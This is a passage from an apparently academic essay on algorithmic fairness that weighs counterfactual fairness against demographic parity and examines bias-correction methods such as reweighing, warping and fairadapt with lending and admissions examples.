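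A longer imagined history contains more such choices. If Bob's grandparents had been white, they might have married other people, and Bob might not exist. Predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan if their employer raised their pay this year requires few guesses about people's choices. This is a reason to make the imagined change as late as possible, but a late change leaves earlier injustices in place. A borrower who receives fair pay from this year on still has the schooling and savings they had before. Removing more injustice from the imagined world therefore usually makes it less well defined.

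### Worlds in which nobody changes group

The FiND world, in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, can be defined without deciding who Bob's parents are. But it is unclear what should replace the effects it removes, for example which group's wages everyone should receive.

The constitutive objection, however, applies more directly to the FiND world than to counterfactual fairness, because the FiND world changes the social patterns themselves and not just one person's place in them. If gender partly consists of differences in work and pay, people in a FiND world do not have genders in our sense. Similarly, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider how a university would treat women if men and women applied to study mathematics at equal rates. They doubt that the answer shows whether the university discriminates now, when the rates are unequal.

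A change in the meaning of gender may be part of what makes an imagined world fairer, so it need not be an objection to using that world as a standard. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves think antidiscrimination efforts should aim to change the meaning of social categories. The harder problem is predicting what else would change. A modeler who removes the effects of gender on savings and pay usually keeps the equation that relates savings and pay to repayment. Kohler-Hausmann questions this kind of step in health research, asking why race and health would be related as they are now if black families had the same incomes as white families. The same doubt applies to lending, since a society without gender inequality might also divide childcare and household debt differently.

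The problem with individual counterfactuals affects the FiND world only when someone applies that world to individuals. In the test example, both groups have a mean score of 70 in a world without the penalty, whatever the value of ρ. But assigning a particular applicant a score in that world requires an assumption about ρ. Bothmann and colleagues' method keeps each person's rank, which amounts to assuming ρ = 1.

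Waldron's argument applies when the FiND world changes things that people choose. In the earlier lending example, giving both groups the same mix of occupations meant treating some freelancers as salaried employees, although nobody knows whether they would have taken those jobs. The mix came from the other group, whose members also chose their work in an unequal society. For example, fewer men might choose salaried jobs if they weren't under pressure to be the main earner.

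The construct space contains the true values of the qualities a decision is meant to rest on. It is better defined when those values are facts about the actual world, such as whether a borrower repaid, which an audit might establish without asking what would have happened in other circumstances. Other qualities are less clear. Kohler-Hausmann considers how a researcher might give a black and a white job applicant equal education. Segregation and neglect have left many black neighborhoods with worse schools, so employers may not treat the same high school diploma as equal evidence of education. Placing the two applicants in construct space requires deciding whether "education" means what they learned or what they achieved with the schooling available to them. If it means what they could have learned at equally good schools, the construct space contains a counterfactual.

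### The ideal world as a stipulation

A modeler can avoid most of these objections by stipulating an ideal world instead of trying to discover what would have happened. Engineers do something similar when they test a bridge design against a specified load without claiming that the load will ever occur. A bank could specify that both groups receive group 1's wages and that everyone keeps their rank within their group, and then judge its model by how well it would predict repayment under those conditions. This would not depend on there being a fact about who a borrower's parents might have been or what jobs earlier generations would have chosen, or on the claim that race or sex can vary while everything else stays the same.

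Kasirzadeh and Smart's list of questions for checking counterfactual methods is also useful for writing such a specification. The questions include which account of race the designers have adopted and why, whom they consulted, what they lose by turning race into a variable, and whether their choices could harm efforts to reduce injustice.

Stipulating a world does not justify choosing it, and the reasons for choosing one world over another must be moral or practical. Anyone who gives this reply therefore accepts Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point that a causal model cannot provide a theory of fair treatment. Whether a lender should act on the chosen standard in an unjust society is a separate question.

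Part of the specification can also be challenged on the facts. The bank can stipulate that everyone receives the same wage, but if it says that its current applicants would repay more often on that wage, that is a causal claim and could be false. Evidence from actual pay rises could support or undermine it, at least for groups of borrowers.

A stipulated world also cannot show what discrimination did to a particular person. In the fictional mortgage example, Amina is much more likely to repay in a world without the effects of gender. If that world is stipulated, her estimated probability of repaying there shows how she fares under the chosen standard. She could use it to challenge a bank that had adopted the standard, but it would not prove that she would have been a safe borrower had she never faced sexism. The confidence interval around her privilege score has the same limitation, because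 it covers only statistical uncertainty within one specified world. A different choice of reference group or ρ could put her score outside it.

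## The argument that current methods already aim at an unbiased world

Anyone who stipulates an ideal world has to justify the choice. One possible justification is that people who use fairness methods have already chosen an unbiased world, whether or not they describe it that way. The argument runs as follows:

1. A fairness constraint lowers a model's accuracy on the recorded data.
2. The people who impose the constraint believe that those data are biased.
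3. If the bias takes one of a few identifiable forms, the constrained model is the most accurate one in the unbiased distribution.
4. The best explanation of what these people are doing is therefore that they want a model that does well in an unbiased world.

The seemingly odd choice of a less accurate model makes sense if the goal is to predict outcomes in an unbiased world rather than those in the recorded data. With the distorted loan file, for example, lending to everyone satisfies demographic parity and matches the true outcomes more often than refusing all of group 2 does, even though it matches the recorded outcomes less often. But people may accept lower accuracy for other reasons, such as obeying the law, so the argument succeeds only if aiming at an unbiased world explains their choice better than those reasons do.

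### Accuracy losses and beliefs about bias

As a matter of logic, a fairness constraint is almost certain to reduce accuracy on recorded data. The constraint rules out some models, and the most accurate one left cannot fit the same data better than the most accurate model overall. It can fit equally well only if the most accurate model overall already meets the constraint. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, describes maximizing accuracy under a fairness constraint as the field's usual approach, but notes that trade-offs do not always appear in practice. Researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had. Those gains come from changing the data, so they are compatible with a loss of accuracy when the data stay fixed.

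Many researchers also start from the belief that the data are biased. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) aim to predict fairly when "the existing outcomes are already biased." Silva warns that predicting such outcomes as they stand can pervert the purpose of machine learning.

However, people may call data biased either because staff recorded them badly or because they accurately reflect an unjust society. The theorems that support the argument cover faults in how people are selected for a dataset and, to a lesser extent, in how staff label them, but not accurate records of unjust treatment. They therefore cannot explain why someone who objects to such records would impose a fairness constraint.

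### Three steps from an ideal to a model

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) criticize the field in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, but their description of it supports the argument. They divide most technical work on fairness into three steps. Researchers first choose a fairness ideal, such as that decisions should affect all protected groups alike or that group membership should make no difference. These ideals come from legal cases, people's intuitions about fair allocation and, less often, political philosophers such as John Rawls. Researchers then choose a metric for how far a model is from parity and treat that distance as the distance from the ideal. Finally, they adjust the training data, the learning algorithm or the cutoffs to get the most useful model that keeps the distance small.

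Fazelpour and Lipton call this small-scale ideal theorizing. In political philosophy, ideal theory first describes a just society and then judges the actual one by its distance from it. A fairness metric does something similar for a single decision-maker. (They doubt that such an ideal is a good guide to action in an unjust society, but one can share that doubt and still accept their description of the field.)

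The same ideal can be expressed by different metrics. The ideal that group membership should make no difference could mean that decisions are statistically independent of A, or that A has a negligible causal effect on them. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail the other, so researchers who share an ideal may still disagree about which models are fair.

The description supports the argument only in part. Researchers measure distance from an ideal, but most of the ideals that Fazelpour and Lipton list concern decisions. A regulator can require equal acceptance rates without any view about who would repay in a fair society. The argument requires an ideal that also includes people's outcomes, because a model can be accurate in an unbiased world only if there are outcomes there to predict.

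### The world that a method presupposes

One can also work backward from a method to the world in which it would give the right answers. Take a file of 120 people, with 40 positives and 20 negatives in group 1, and 20 positives and 40 negatives in group 2. Reweighing gives each person the weight

P(A) P(Y) / P(A, Y)

where each probability is a share of the file. Positives from group 1 make up a third of the file but would make up a quarter if group and label were independent, so each gets a weight of 0.75. Each of group 1's negatives gets a weight of 1.5. Group 2 has the same weights with the labels swapped, and the weighted file contains the equivalent of 30 positives and 30 negatives in each group.

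Favier and colleagues show that this calculation exactly undoes one kind of selection bias, in which the overall share of positives stays the same. Suppose the population had 40 positives and 40 negatives in each group, and the dataset lost half of group 1's negatives and half of group 2's positives. Half of the people are positives both before and after the loss, so reweighing restores the original proportions in each group. Someone who reweighs a dataset acts as though it had lost people in a similar way. In Favier and colleagues' simulations, however, reweighing did worse under selection bias than they expected. They could not explain why, but suspected the type of model they had used.

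Training without the protected attribute A assumes a world in which the label is independent of A given the features X. The earlier dataset on degrees fits such a world if someone changed a third of the women's positive labels to negative. The correct probabilities for both sexes are then 0.75 with a master's degree and 1 with a doctorate. A model trained on the uncorrected dataset without sex as a feature also treats men and women alike, but it predicts 28/40 = 0.7 for a master's degree and 27/30 = 0.9 for a doctorate. The independence assumption is correct, but the predictions are too low because the model averages the men's correct labels with the women's distorted ones.

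In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly that all pre-processing methods, which change the training data, aim to find an "ideal" distribution close to the original. They define a distribution as ideal if the most useful classifier on it is exactly fair, however one weighs different mistakes, so that fairness and accuracy do not conflict. Such a distribution need not be accurate or just. If every employer underpaid everyone and only 20 percent of each group repaid their loans, a dataset that recorded only group and repayment would be ideal by this definition.

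The choice of a method is therefore weak evidence of what its users want. Ordinary training also presupposes a world in which the record is accurate and complete, but many people who use it have probably never considered whether their own record is. People who believe in a particular unbiased world have a reason to choose the method that suits it, but others may choose the same method without holding that belief.

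### When the counterfactually fair model is the most accurate

Anthis and Veitch give the argument its main mathematical support. Their first theorem compares a biased sample with a target distribution that has no selection effects. Take the counterfactually fair model with the lowest expected loss on the sample, where the loss is a measure such as squared error that rewards accurate probabilities. That model also has the lowest loss of any model on the target, fair or unfair, if either of these conditions holds:

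- The association between Y and A comes from selection on the label, and the share of positives is the same in the sample and the target.
- The association between Y and A comes from selection on the predictors.

The file of 120 people meets the condition for selection on the label. In the target, half of each group is positive. A model that uses group membership learns the recorded rates of 2/3 and 1/3, while one that ignores it gives everyone 1/2. If a group's true rate is p and the model predicts q, its average squared error is

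p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which gives these results:

| Model | Prediction for group 1 | Prediction for group 2 | Error in the sample | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group membership | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Ignores group membership | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A model that uses group membership is more accurate in the sample than one that does not, but less accurate in the target. A developer who tested both models only on recorded data would see a fairness-accuracy trade-off that does not exist in the target.

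To see why the theorem holds, let Z be the part of the features that A does not affect, which is all the information a counterfactually fair model can use. Selection on the label depends only on Y and A, so it does not change how Z varies among people with the same label. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Y | Z) = P(Z | Y) P(Y) / P(Z)

If P(Y) is also the same in the sample and the target, then every term on the right-hand side is too, and the best prediction from Z is the same in both. In the target, A adds no information about Y beyond what Z contains, so no other model can do better.

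The requirement that the share of positives stay the same is restrictive, because selection often removes positives from one group with no matching change elsewhere. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 who took a test, half of group 2's positives were missing, so positives made up only 43 percent of the sample instead of 50 percent. A model that uses only the test score predicts 600/800 = 0.75 for high scorers instead of the correct 0.8, and about 0.16 for low scorers instead of 0.2. These predictions are closer to the truth on average than those of a model that also uses group membership, but they are too low for everyone, including group 1, whose records were complete.

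Selection on the predictors needs no such requirement. Suppose a bank has repayment records only for its own customers, and people's finances and protected attribute affect whether they choose that bank. This changes how many people in the data have each value of Z but not how often people with a given value repay, so the model learns the right probabilities.

Anthis and Veitch prove no similar result for measurement error, because a model trained on wrong labels learns to predict wrong labels. In the distorted loan file, the counterfactual fairness constraint makes the predictions equal but doesn't correct them. The best predictor that satisfies it gives everyone 0.5, although the true rate is 0.6. A bank that needs 0.55 to break even would therefore refuse everyone, even though lending to everyone would be profitable.

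### Matching metrics to biases

Counterfactuals are unobservable, so Anthis and Veitch also ask when a group metric could stand in for counterfactual fairness. A counterfactually fair model depends only on Z, so the answer turns on how the bias relates Z to A in the data. They pair three biases with three metrics:

| Bias | Example | Metric equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not who commits one | Demographic parity |
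| Selection on the label | Disease and socioeconomic status both affect who has lab tests, and the data cover only people with test results | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Finances and a protected attribute both affect who borrows from a particular bank | Calibration |

With measurement error, A affects the recorded label but has no connection to Z, so a model based on Z gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. Selection connects A to Z within the sample. For example, if illness and wealth each make a person more likely to be tested, poor people who were tested are more likely to be ill than rich people who were tested, even if illness is equally common in both groups. In the sample, predictions based on Z then differ between the groups overall, but not between rich and poor people with the same label.

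The test with missing people fits this pattern. The correct model violates demographic parity on that sample, but it satisfies equalized odds because 80 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives in each group are high scorers.

These pairings offer a way around the impossibility theorem, since a developer who knows the bias can choose one metric and ignore the others. The choice is harder if the data has several biases. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study data in which a disadvantaged group has some positive examples missing, some mislabeled as negative, or both. They assume that the groups have equal true base rates and that the best classifier for each group makes random errors at the same rate. Under a further condition on the noise and the size of the groups, the best classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is also the best classifier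 on unbiased data. Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that concerns people with positive labels. Full equalized odds also works for missing positives but fails for mislabeled ones, because the best classifier correctly accepts many of the mislabeled people, and these acceptances count as false positives that occur only in the disadvantaged group.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that Blum and Stangl's condition is necessary as well as sufficient in that setting. They also derive conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier, although Blum and Stangl had considered it inadequate. This result makes sense when mislabeling is the only bias, because mislabeling does not change whom a classifier accepts.

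### The experiment on income data

Anthis and Veitch tested their results on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records with income as the label. They invented a protected attribute by randomly assigning people to two groups of equal size. To make the attribute affect a feature, they changed the recorded race of most people in one group to "Other." They used the resulting data as the target and made three biased versions of it, each by applying one bias to members of that group with a probability of 0.5 for selection on the label and 0.8 for the other two biases.

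Their counterfactually fair model averages the predictions of an ordinary model f, which uses both A and X:

P(A = 1) f(X, 1) + P(A = 0) f(X, 0)

Every person gets the average of the prediction they would receive as a member of each group, weighted by the sizes of the groups. The researchers compared this model with f itself, with one that leaves out A, and with one trained directly on the target. The table shows the share of correct predictions:

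| Bias | Biased data: uses A | Biased data: fair | Target: uses A | Target: leaves out A | Target: fair | Target: trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.828 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.820 | 0.867 |
| Selection on the label | 0.877 | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.868 |

As the theorem predicts, when selection depends on the label, the fair model is less accurate than the ordinary one on the biased data but more accurate on the target, where it matches the model trained on the target. When selection depends on the predictors, all the models do about equally well, so fairness has little effect on accuracy.

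Under measurement error, the fair model is almost 6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model on the biased data and less than 2 points more accurate on the target. Its target accuracy is 0.820, compared with 0.867 for the model trained on correct labels. The constraint therefore closes only about a quarter of the gap between the ordinary model and the model trained on correct labels.

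The group metrics match the predicted pairings closely. These are the sizes of the fair model's gaps between the groups:

| Bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

The experiment shows that the theory works with an ordinary learning algorithm and a finite dataset. It cannot show that biases in real data have these forms, because the researchers invented the protected attribute and gave it no effect on anyone's income.

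### Associations that are not spurious

The averaging method depends on an assumption that may not hold for income, because race and sex do affect people's incomes. Anthis and Veitch assume that the association between the label Y and group membership A is "purely spurious." Formally, Y is independent of the features X given A and the features Z that A does not affect. Once someone knows a person's group and Z, the other features add no information about the label.

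This fails in the unjust lending world if employers differ in how much they discriminate. For example, two members of group 2 may both have an ability of 0.5, but one receives the fair wage and repays, while the other receives 80 percent of it and defaults. Pay then helps predict repayment even when ability and group membership are known, although the difference in pay is due to discrimination. Both predictions in the average over groups use the borrower's actual pay, so the underpaid borrower still gets a lower score.

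*CAFP* (2026) proposes a similar method with a related limit. The method averages a model's predictions over both values of the protected attribute, which guarantees exact demographic parity only if the groups are equally large and the attribute is independent of the features. Otherwise, it typically reduces the disparity without removing it. Race and sex are rarely independent of the features.

The first theorem does not apply to the unjust lending world either, because the association between group and repayment comes from pay, not selection. The earlier comparison with the FiND world showed that the best counterfactually fair predictor on the bank's file gives predictions that are too low for a world where everyone earns group 1's wage. Anthis and Veitch present the purely spurious case as a starting point and hope that later work will go beyond it. For now, the premise that the constrained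 model is best holds for some distorted samples, but their theorems do not extend it to unjust societies.

### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter claim a much simpler relationship than Anthis and Veitch do, arguing that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent, whatever the bias. If they are right, a developer needs no causal model to choose between the two criteria, and there is much less reason to think that different biases call for different constraints.

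One half of the claim is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter assume that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute, so a counterfactually fair model based on those factors gives each group the same distribution of predictions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for graduate admissions, assuming that no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables. Kusner and colleagues had already shown in an appendix that parity follows if the protected attribute and the features fully determine the background factors a model uses.

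Silva accepts this half of the argument for simple causal models but points out that it does not hold in general. A model may also use traits that A does not affect but that differ between groups for other reasons, such as selection bias. In the test with missing people, predictions based on the score alone are counterfactually fair, but the correct ones violate parity on the sample.

The other half of the claim, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, has a weaker basis. Rosenblatt and Witter take any model that satisfies parity and call its prediction a background factor, u. They then define a new model that outputs u. Changing a person's group while keeping u fixed leaves the new model's prediction unchanged, so the new model is counterfactually fair by construction.

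Silva replies that calling a prediction a background factor does not make it one. Whether a person's prediction would stay the same if their group changed depends on how group membership affects their features. The earlier five-point adjustment to test scores, for instance, always produced parity but was counterfactually fair only if applicants would keep their rank in the other group. On Silva's account, parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

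Rosenblatt and Witter state that their setting allows any causal model, and they cite an earlier proof that the implication can fail once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem is correct in that setting but of little practical use. A company that may choose the causal model after seeing its predictions can declare any predictive model with parity counterfactually fair, so the declaration adds no information beyond parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the equivalence as established, without that condition, and counts it against counterfactual fairness.

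Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, give a more precise connection. In their example, V is a student's ability, which is independent of gender, and both affect the student's coursework. They prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at every level of ability:

P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a′)

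for every prediction level y, ability v and pair of groups. Parity overall is not enough. Suppose each group has 50 strong and 50 weak students, and a college accepts the strong ones from group 1 and the weak ones from group 2. It accepts half of each group, so it satisfies ordinary demographic parity, but no student would receive the same decision in the other group.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the developer can work out each student's ability from their gender and coursework. Second, the counterfactual student keeps the same ability but gets a fresh draw of luck, such as whether a noisy neighbor disrupted their homework. The usual three-step procedure instead keeps every background factor fixed. Generali Lince and colleagues therefore explain that parity needs knowledge of each student's ability to become counterfactual fairness, but nobody observes ability directly.

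The dispute also bears on Anthis and Veitch's pairings, which run in both directions. The pairings assume faithfulness, which here means that causal effects do not cancel out exactly. This is reasonable for an unadjusted model, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. But methods that enforce parity often work by making effects cancel, as the five extra points do. Anthis and Veitch propose using such methods to achieve counterfactual fairness, but the equivalence is least reliable for these methods. Using the metrics to find violations is safer. If measurement error is the only bias, a model that fails demographic parity is not counterfactually fair.

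### Legal limits and fair shares

A company might impose a fairness constraint for reasons unrelated to an unbiased distribution. Favier and colleagues contrast their own approach with an older one that they call the legal constraint framework. In that framework, a fairness measure is a limit that the law could enforce, and the goal is to find the most accurate model within that limit. Any loss of accuracy is then a consequence of compliance. A lender that trusts its data might still use a constraint for this reason, which the argument cannot explain.

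Favier and colleagues consider the legal framework inadequate because, according to legal scholars, no strict mathematical definition captures what the law means by discrimination. Anthis and Veitch give the example of *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Georgia death penalty case in which the US Supreme Court held that a disparity between racial groups was not enough to prove discrimination. This is a good objection to treating a metric as the law, but companies can still adopt one in the hope of staying out of court.

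Fairness constraints can also distribute benefits and burdens. Silva separates predictions from decisions. A college might predict each applicant's grades and then set a minimum intake from poorer backgrounds, even if the predictions are accurate. *CAFP* similarly lists compliance, equity and interpretability as reasons for parity in loans or scholarships, but warns that exact parity may ignore legitimate differences in the predictions.

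Silva's most difficult case is a business owner who faces prejudice in the community where the business will operate. The owner is more likely to default than an equally able competitor from another background, and a record of such defaults would be accurate. Silva asks whether a loan helps the owner when the risk of default is real. Part of the answer is that others could share the cost of failure, for example through public or charitable funds, or tax incentives for banks. A lender could also use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and counterfactually fair predictions to rank the rest.

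This reasoning depends partly on an unbiased world, since the loan seems fair partly because of the prospects the owner would have without prejudice. But it is mainly about who should pay if the business fails, which is a question only in the actual world. So although the argument's explanation works best when the record is wrong, a distributive explanation works better when the record is accurate but reflects an unjust society.

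### Intentions and justifications

The argument concludes that most designers already want an unbiased world, but the researchers whose theorems support it present this aim as new or different, which suggests that most designers did not already share it. Blum and Stangl call recovery from biased data "a different motivation" from the usual concerns about unfair treatment, and they set aside whether fairness constraints are desirable in themselves. Anthis and Veitch describe accuracy in an unbiased target as a novel reason for counterfactual fairness, and Favier and colleagues offer the fair world as an alternative to existing practice.

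The way researchers test their models also counts against the conclusion. Rosenblatt and Witter assume that recorded outcomes are biased, but they compare methods by how closely they predict those outcomes. On the law-school data, they report errors of 0.919 and 0.921 for two simple methods that move each student to the same rank in the overall distribution, 0.936 for the counterfactually fair model based on knowledge, and 0.881 for an unconstrained model. They count the lower errors as an advantage of the simple methods. Measuring accuracy in an unbiased world would require a different test, because the model with the larger error on recorded outcomes could be more accurate there.

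The same theorems are more useful for justifying fairness constraints than as evidence of what their inventors intended. Blum and Stangl point out that their results give even a decision-maker who cares mainly about accuracy a reason to use a fairness constraint. That reason holds whatever the method's inventor had in mind. Good intentions are also not enough to justify a constraint, since an employer who sincerely wants to predict well in an unbiased world but forces parity on a sample with missing people will move away from the correct model.

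To use this justification, a company has to say which bias it believes its data contain, and that belief could be wrong. Suppose a bank requires equal acceptance rates because it thinks its staff misrecorded group 2's repayments, and an audit finds that the records were accurate. The bank would then have lost its reason for the constraint. A bank that adopted the same constraint to comply with the law, or to share the burden of unequal pay, could accept the audit's finding and keep the constraint.

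## Estimating unbiased-world data from biased data

A bank that has chosen an ideal world only has records from the actual one, so it has to estimate what those records would look like in the ideal world. Several methods do this, and each relies on at least one assumption that cannot be tested with any data.

### Moving a person to the same rank

Bothmann and colleagues estimate a FiND world using the rank matching described earlier, which they call warping. Warping gives each person the value at the same rank in a reference group.

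Suppose that annual incomes, in thousands, are normally distributed in both groups. Group 2 has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. Group 1, the reference group, has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Someone in group 2 who earns 44 is (44 − 40)/8 = 0.5 standard deviations above the group's mean, and so earns more than 69 percent of the group. The income at the same rank in group 1 is

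50 + 0.5 × 10 = 55

In general, let F₁(x) and F₂(x) be the shares of groups 1 and 2 that earn x or less. An income of x in group 2 becomes F₁⁻¹(F₂(x)). With these numbers, the formula raises every income in group 2 by 25 percent. Adding the difference in means would instead turn an income of 44 into 54 and leave group 2's incomes less spread out than group 1's.

If income affects savings, the bank must warp income first. Suppose group 2 members who earn 44 have average savings of 6 with a standard deviation of 2. This person has 7, which is again half a standard deviation above average. Group 1 members who earn 55, the person's warped income, have average savings of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so the person's warped savings are 11.5. Matching against group 1 members who earn 44, whose average might be 7.8, would give only 9.3, because it would keep the part of the savings gap that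 comes from lower pay.

The bank warps the outcome last, then trains an ordinary model on the warped data without the protected attribute. For a new applicant, it warps only the features, because the outcome isn't known yet.

Few datasets have enough people of every age to estimate these distributions separately, so Bothmann and colleagues instead fit a model for each group that predicts income from age. They then rank people within each group by their residual, the difference between actual and predicted income. Suppose group 2's model predicts 38 for the person who earns 44, and the residual of 6 is larger than 84 percent of group 2's residuals. If the residual at that rank in group 1 is 7.5 and group 1's model predicts 47 at the same age, the person's new income is 47 + 7.5 = 54.5. This method works well only if residuals have a similar spread at every age. Otherwise, a residual of 6 could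 be unusually high at age 25 but ordinary at 60.

Warping also needs a correct causal graph, which determines what to warp and in what order, and the bank must have measured any common causes of the warped features and the outcome. If family wealth increases both savings and repayment, for example, a model that omits wealth will attribute some of its effect to savings. Giving a person more savings will then raise their predicted repayment too much.

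### When ranks do not carry over

Warping assumes that people would keep their ranks if discrimination ended, which is doubtful if discrimination affects some members of a group more than others. Suppose Dina and Rosa both belong to group 2. Dina's employer pays fairly, and she earns 44. Rosa's employer pays her 40 for work that would earn 60 in group 1. Without discrimination, Dina would still earn 44 and Rosa would earn 60, but warping gives Dina 55 and Rosa 50. A bank that requires an income of 52 would then lend to Dina and refuse Rosa, although only Rosa's fair income meets the requirement.

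If ranks carry over, the data determine each person's counterfactual outcome, as *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) shows. No experiment can show whether ranks carry over, just as none can decide between the two models of the employer's test. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) makes the same point about structural causal models in general. Subject knowledge can still give reasons to doubt the assumption. In medicine, *Causal Models for Estimating the Effects of Weight Gain on Mortality* (2008) rejects a version of it as biologically implausible and estimates average outcomes without it. A lender needs more than averages because it makes decisions about individuals.

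Bothmann and colleagues accept that individual effects cannot be identified, and make rank preservation part of the definition of their fair world. So Dina's 55 is her income in a stipulated world, not a prediction of what a fair employer would pay her. Rosa could still object to the stipulation, because discrimination caused her low rank.

### fairadapt

Plečko and Meinshausen had already proposed matching ranks in this way in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019), and they released the method as the software package fairadapt. Fairadapt estimates a different ideal world, the counterfactual one in which everyone belongs to one baseline group. The two methods can still produce the same numbers, and Leininger and colleagues use both to approximate the FiND world.

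Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024), in *fairadapt*, illustrate the steps with university admissions, using women as the baseline. Gender affects school achievement E and an admission test T, and achievement also affects the test. A man whose achievement is better than that of 70 percent of men receives the value ẽ that is better than that of 70 percent of women. His new test score t̃ then satisfies

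P(T ≥ t | E = e, man) = P(T ≥ t̃ | E = ẽ, woman)

fairadapt computes the final admission score in the same way. It normally estimates these probabilities with quantile regression forests, which are collections of decision trees that estimate a variable's whole distribution given its causes. This lets it account for a spread that changes with age, which the residual shortcut cannot do.

Only the method's claim about individuals depends on the rank assumption. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that even if this assumption is false, any model trained on the adapted data satisfies demographic parity, provided the causal graph is right and the user adapts every feature that the protected attribute affects.

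They also give reasons for the assumption. Matching ranks changes the data as little as possible, measured by the total distance that values move. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) builds on this link to optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Plečko and Meinshausen add that it would be hard to call it fair if very successful people lost their high ranks. This argument is reasonable if those people earned their ranks on equal terms with the rest of their group, but Dina outranks Rosa only because of their employers.

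Categorical features cause a further problem because many people share the same value. In the earlier example of occupations, 60 percent of group 2 and 30 percent of group 1 were freelancers. With group 1 as the baseline, fairadapt randomly changes each freelancer in group 2 to salaried with a probability of one half, so two freelancers with identical records can receive different occupations in the adapted data.

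A user can also exempt a feature if they consider the protected attribute's effect on it fair. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that physical strength might qualify when hiring for a physical job but not when choosing students for an athletics program. The labels still need adapting. Suppose a bank exempts occupation and adapts income, but keeps the original repayment labels. Those labels reflect group 2's lower pay, which the adapted incomes no longer show. The model will then use occupation to predict the difference in repayment between the groups, even if occupation has no effect on repayment.

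Bothmann and colleagues compared the two methods on their 1,000 simulated credit datasets, for which they could also simulate the fair world. In a second version, gender affected age too, but the graph they gave both methods left this effect out.

| Result | No correction | Warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between men's and women's average predictions, correct graph | 0.112 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
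| The same gap, incomplete graph | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Correlation with people's ranks in the simulated fair world, correct graph | – | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Warping and fairadapt both nearly eliminate the gap when the graph is correct, but leave a fifth to a third of it when the graph is missing one arrow. The comparison probably favors warping, because its models had the same mathematical form as the simulation, while fairadapt ran on general-purpose default settings. The simulated fair world gave each woman the value at her rank in the men's distribution, so the experiment could not test whether real people would keep their ranks.

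On the real German credit data, warping changed savings far more than loan amounts. It moved one 22-year-old woman out of the small-savings category, and her predicted probability of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Young women gained the most. But the researchers chose the causal graph for illustration, so these figures are weak evidence about German lending.

### Privilege scores in mortgage and law-school data

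A privilege score is the gap between a person's actual-world and FiND-world predictions. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues estimate the FiND-world predictions with either warping or fairadapt, so the scores also depend on those methods' assumptions.

To get a confidence interval, they repeatedly draw a random sample from the data, redo the warping and retrain both models. In simulations with a correct graph, their 90 percent intervals contained the true score about 97 percent of the time.

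They applied the scores to 14,758 Louisiana mortgage records from 2022, with the outcome being whether the lender issued the loan. Non-white applicants had an average score of −0.249, so their estimated chance of getting a loan was about 25 percentage points lower than in a world where race had no effect. With other features held equal, the difference in scores between white and non-white applicants was 0.22 in Louisiana, 0.10 in Wisconsin and 0.04 in New York County.

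Only 0.067 of the 0.249 came through the loan's amount, its purpose or the applicant's debts. The researchers suggest that the rest reflects direct discrimination or features missing from the data. The data lacked credit history, for example, so a regulator could not tell from the scores alone whether lenders treated equally creditworthy people differently.

In data on 22,407 law students, the average score for Black students' chances of passing the bar exam was −0.149, and 0.111 of this came through the law-school entrance exam. The researchers conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalize entrance exam scores. This follows only if raising a student's entrance exam score also makes them more likely to pass the bar. If the entrance exam mainly reflects earlier schooling, coaching students for it could close the gap in entrance exam scores without changing who passes the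 bar.

### Learning from synthetic fair worlds

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, try to remove the need for a causal graph. FairPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on so many tables that it can make predictions for a new one without further training. Real tables do not contain fair outcomes to learn from, so the researchers generated their own:

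1. They create a random neural network that serves as a structural causal model, with a binary protected attribute A among its inputs.
2. They run it to produce a table of people with values of A, features and biased labels.
3. They set the weights on A's outgoing connections to zero and run it again with the same background factors. This produces the fair labels.
4. They show FairPFN some rows of the biased table, including the biased labels. FairPFN then predicts the fair labels of the other rows from A and the biased features.
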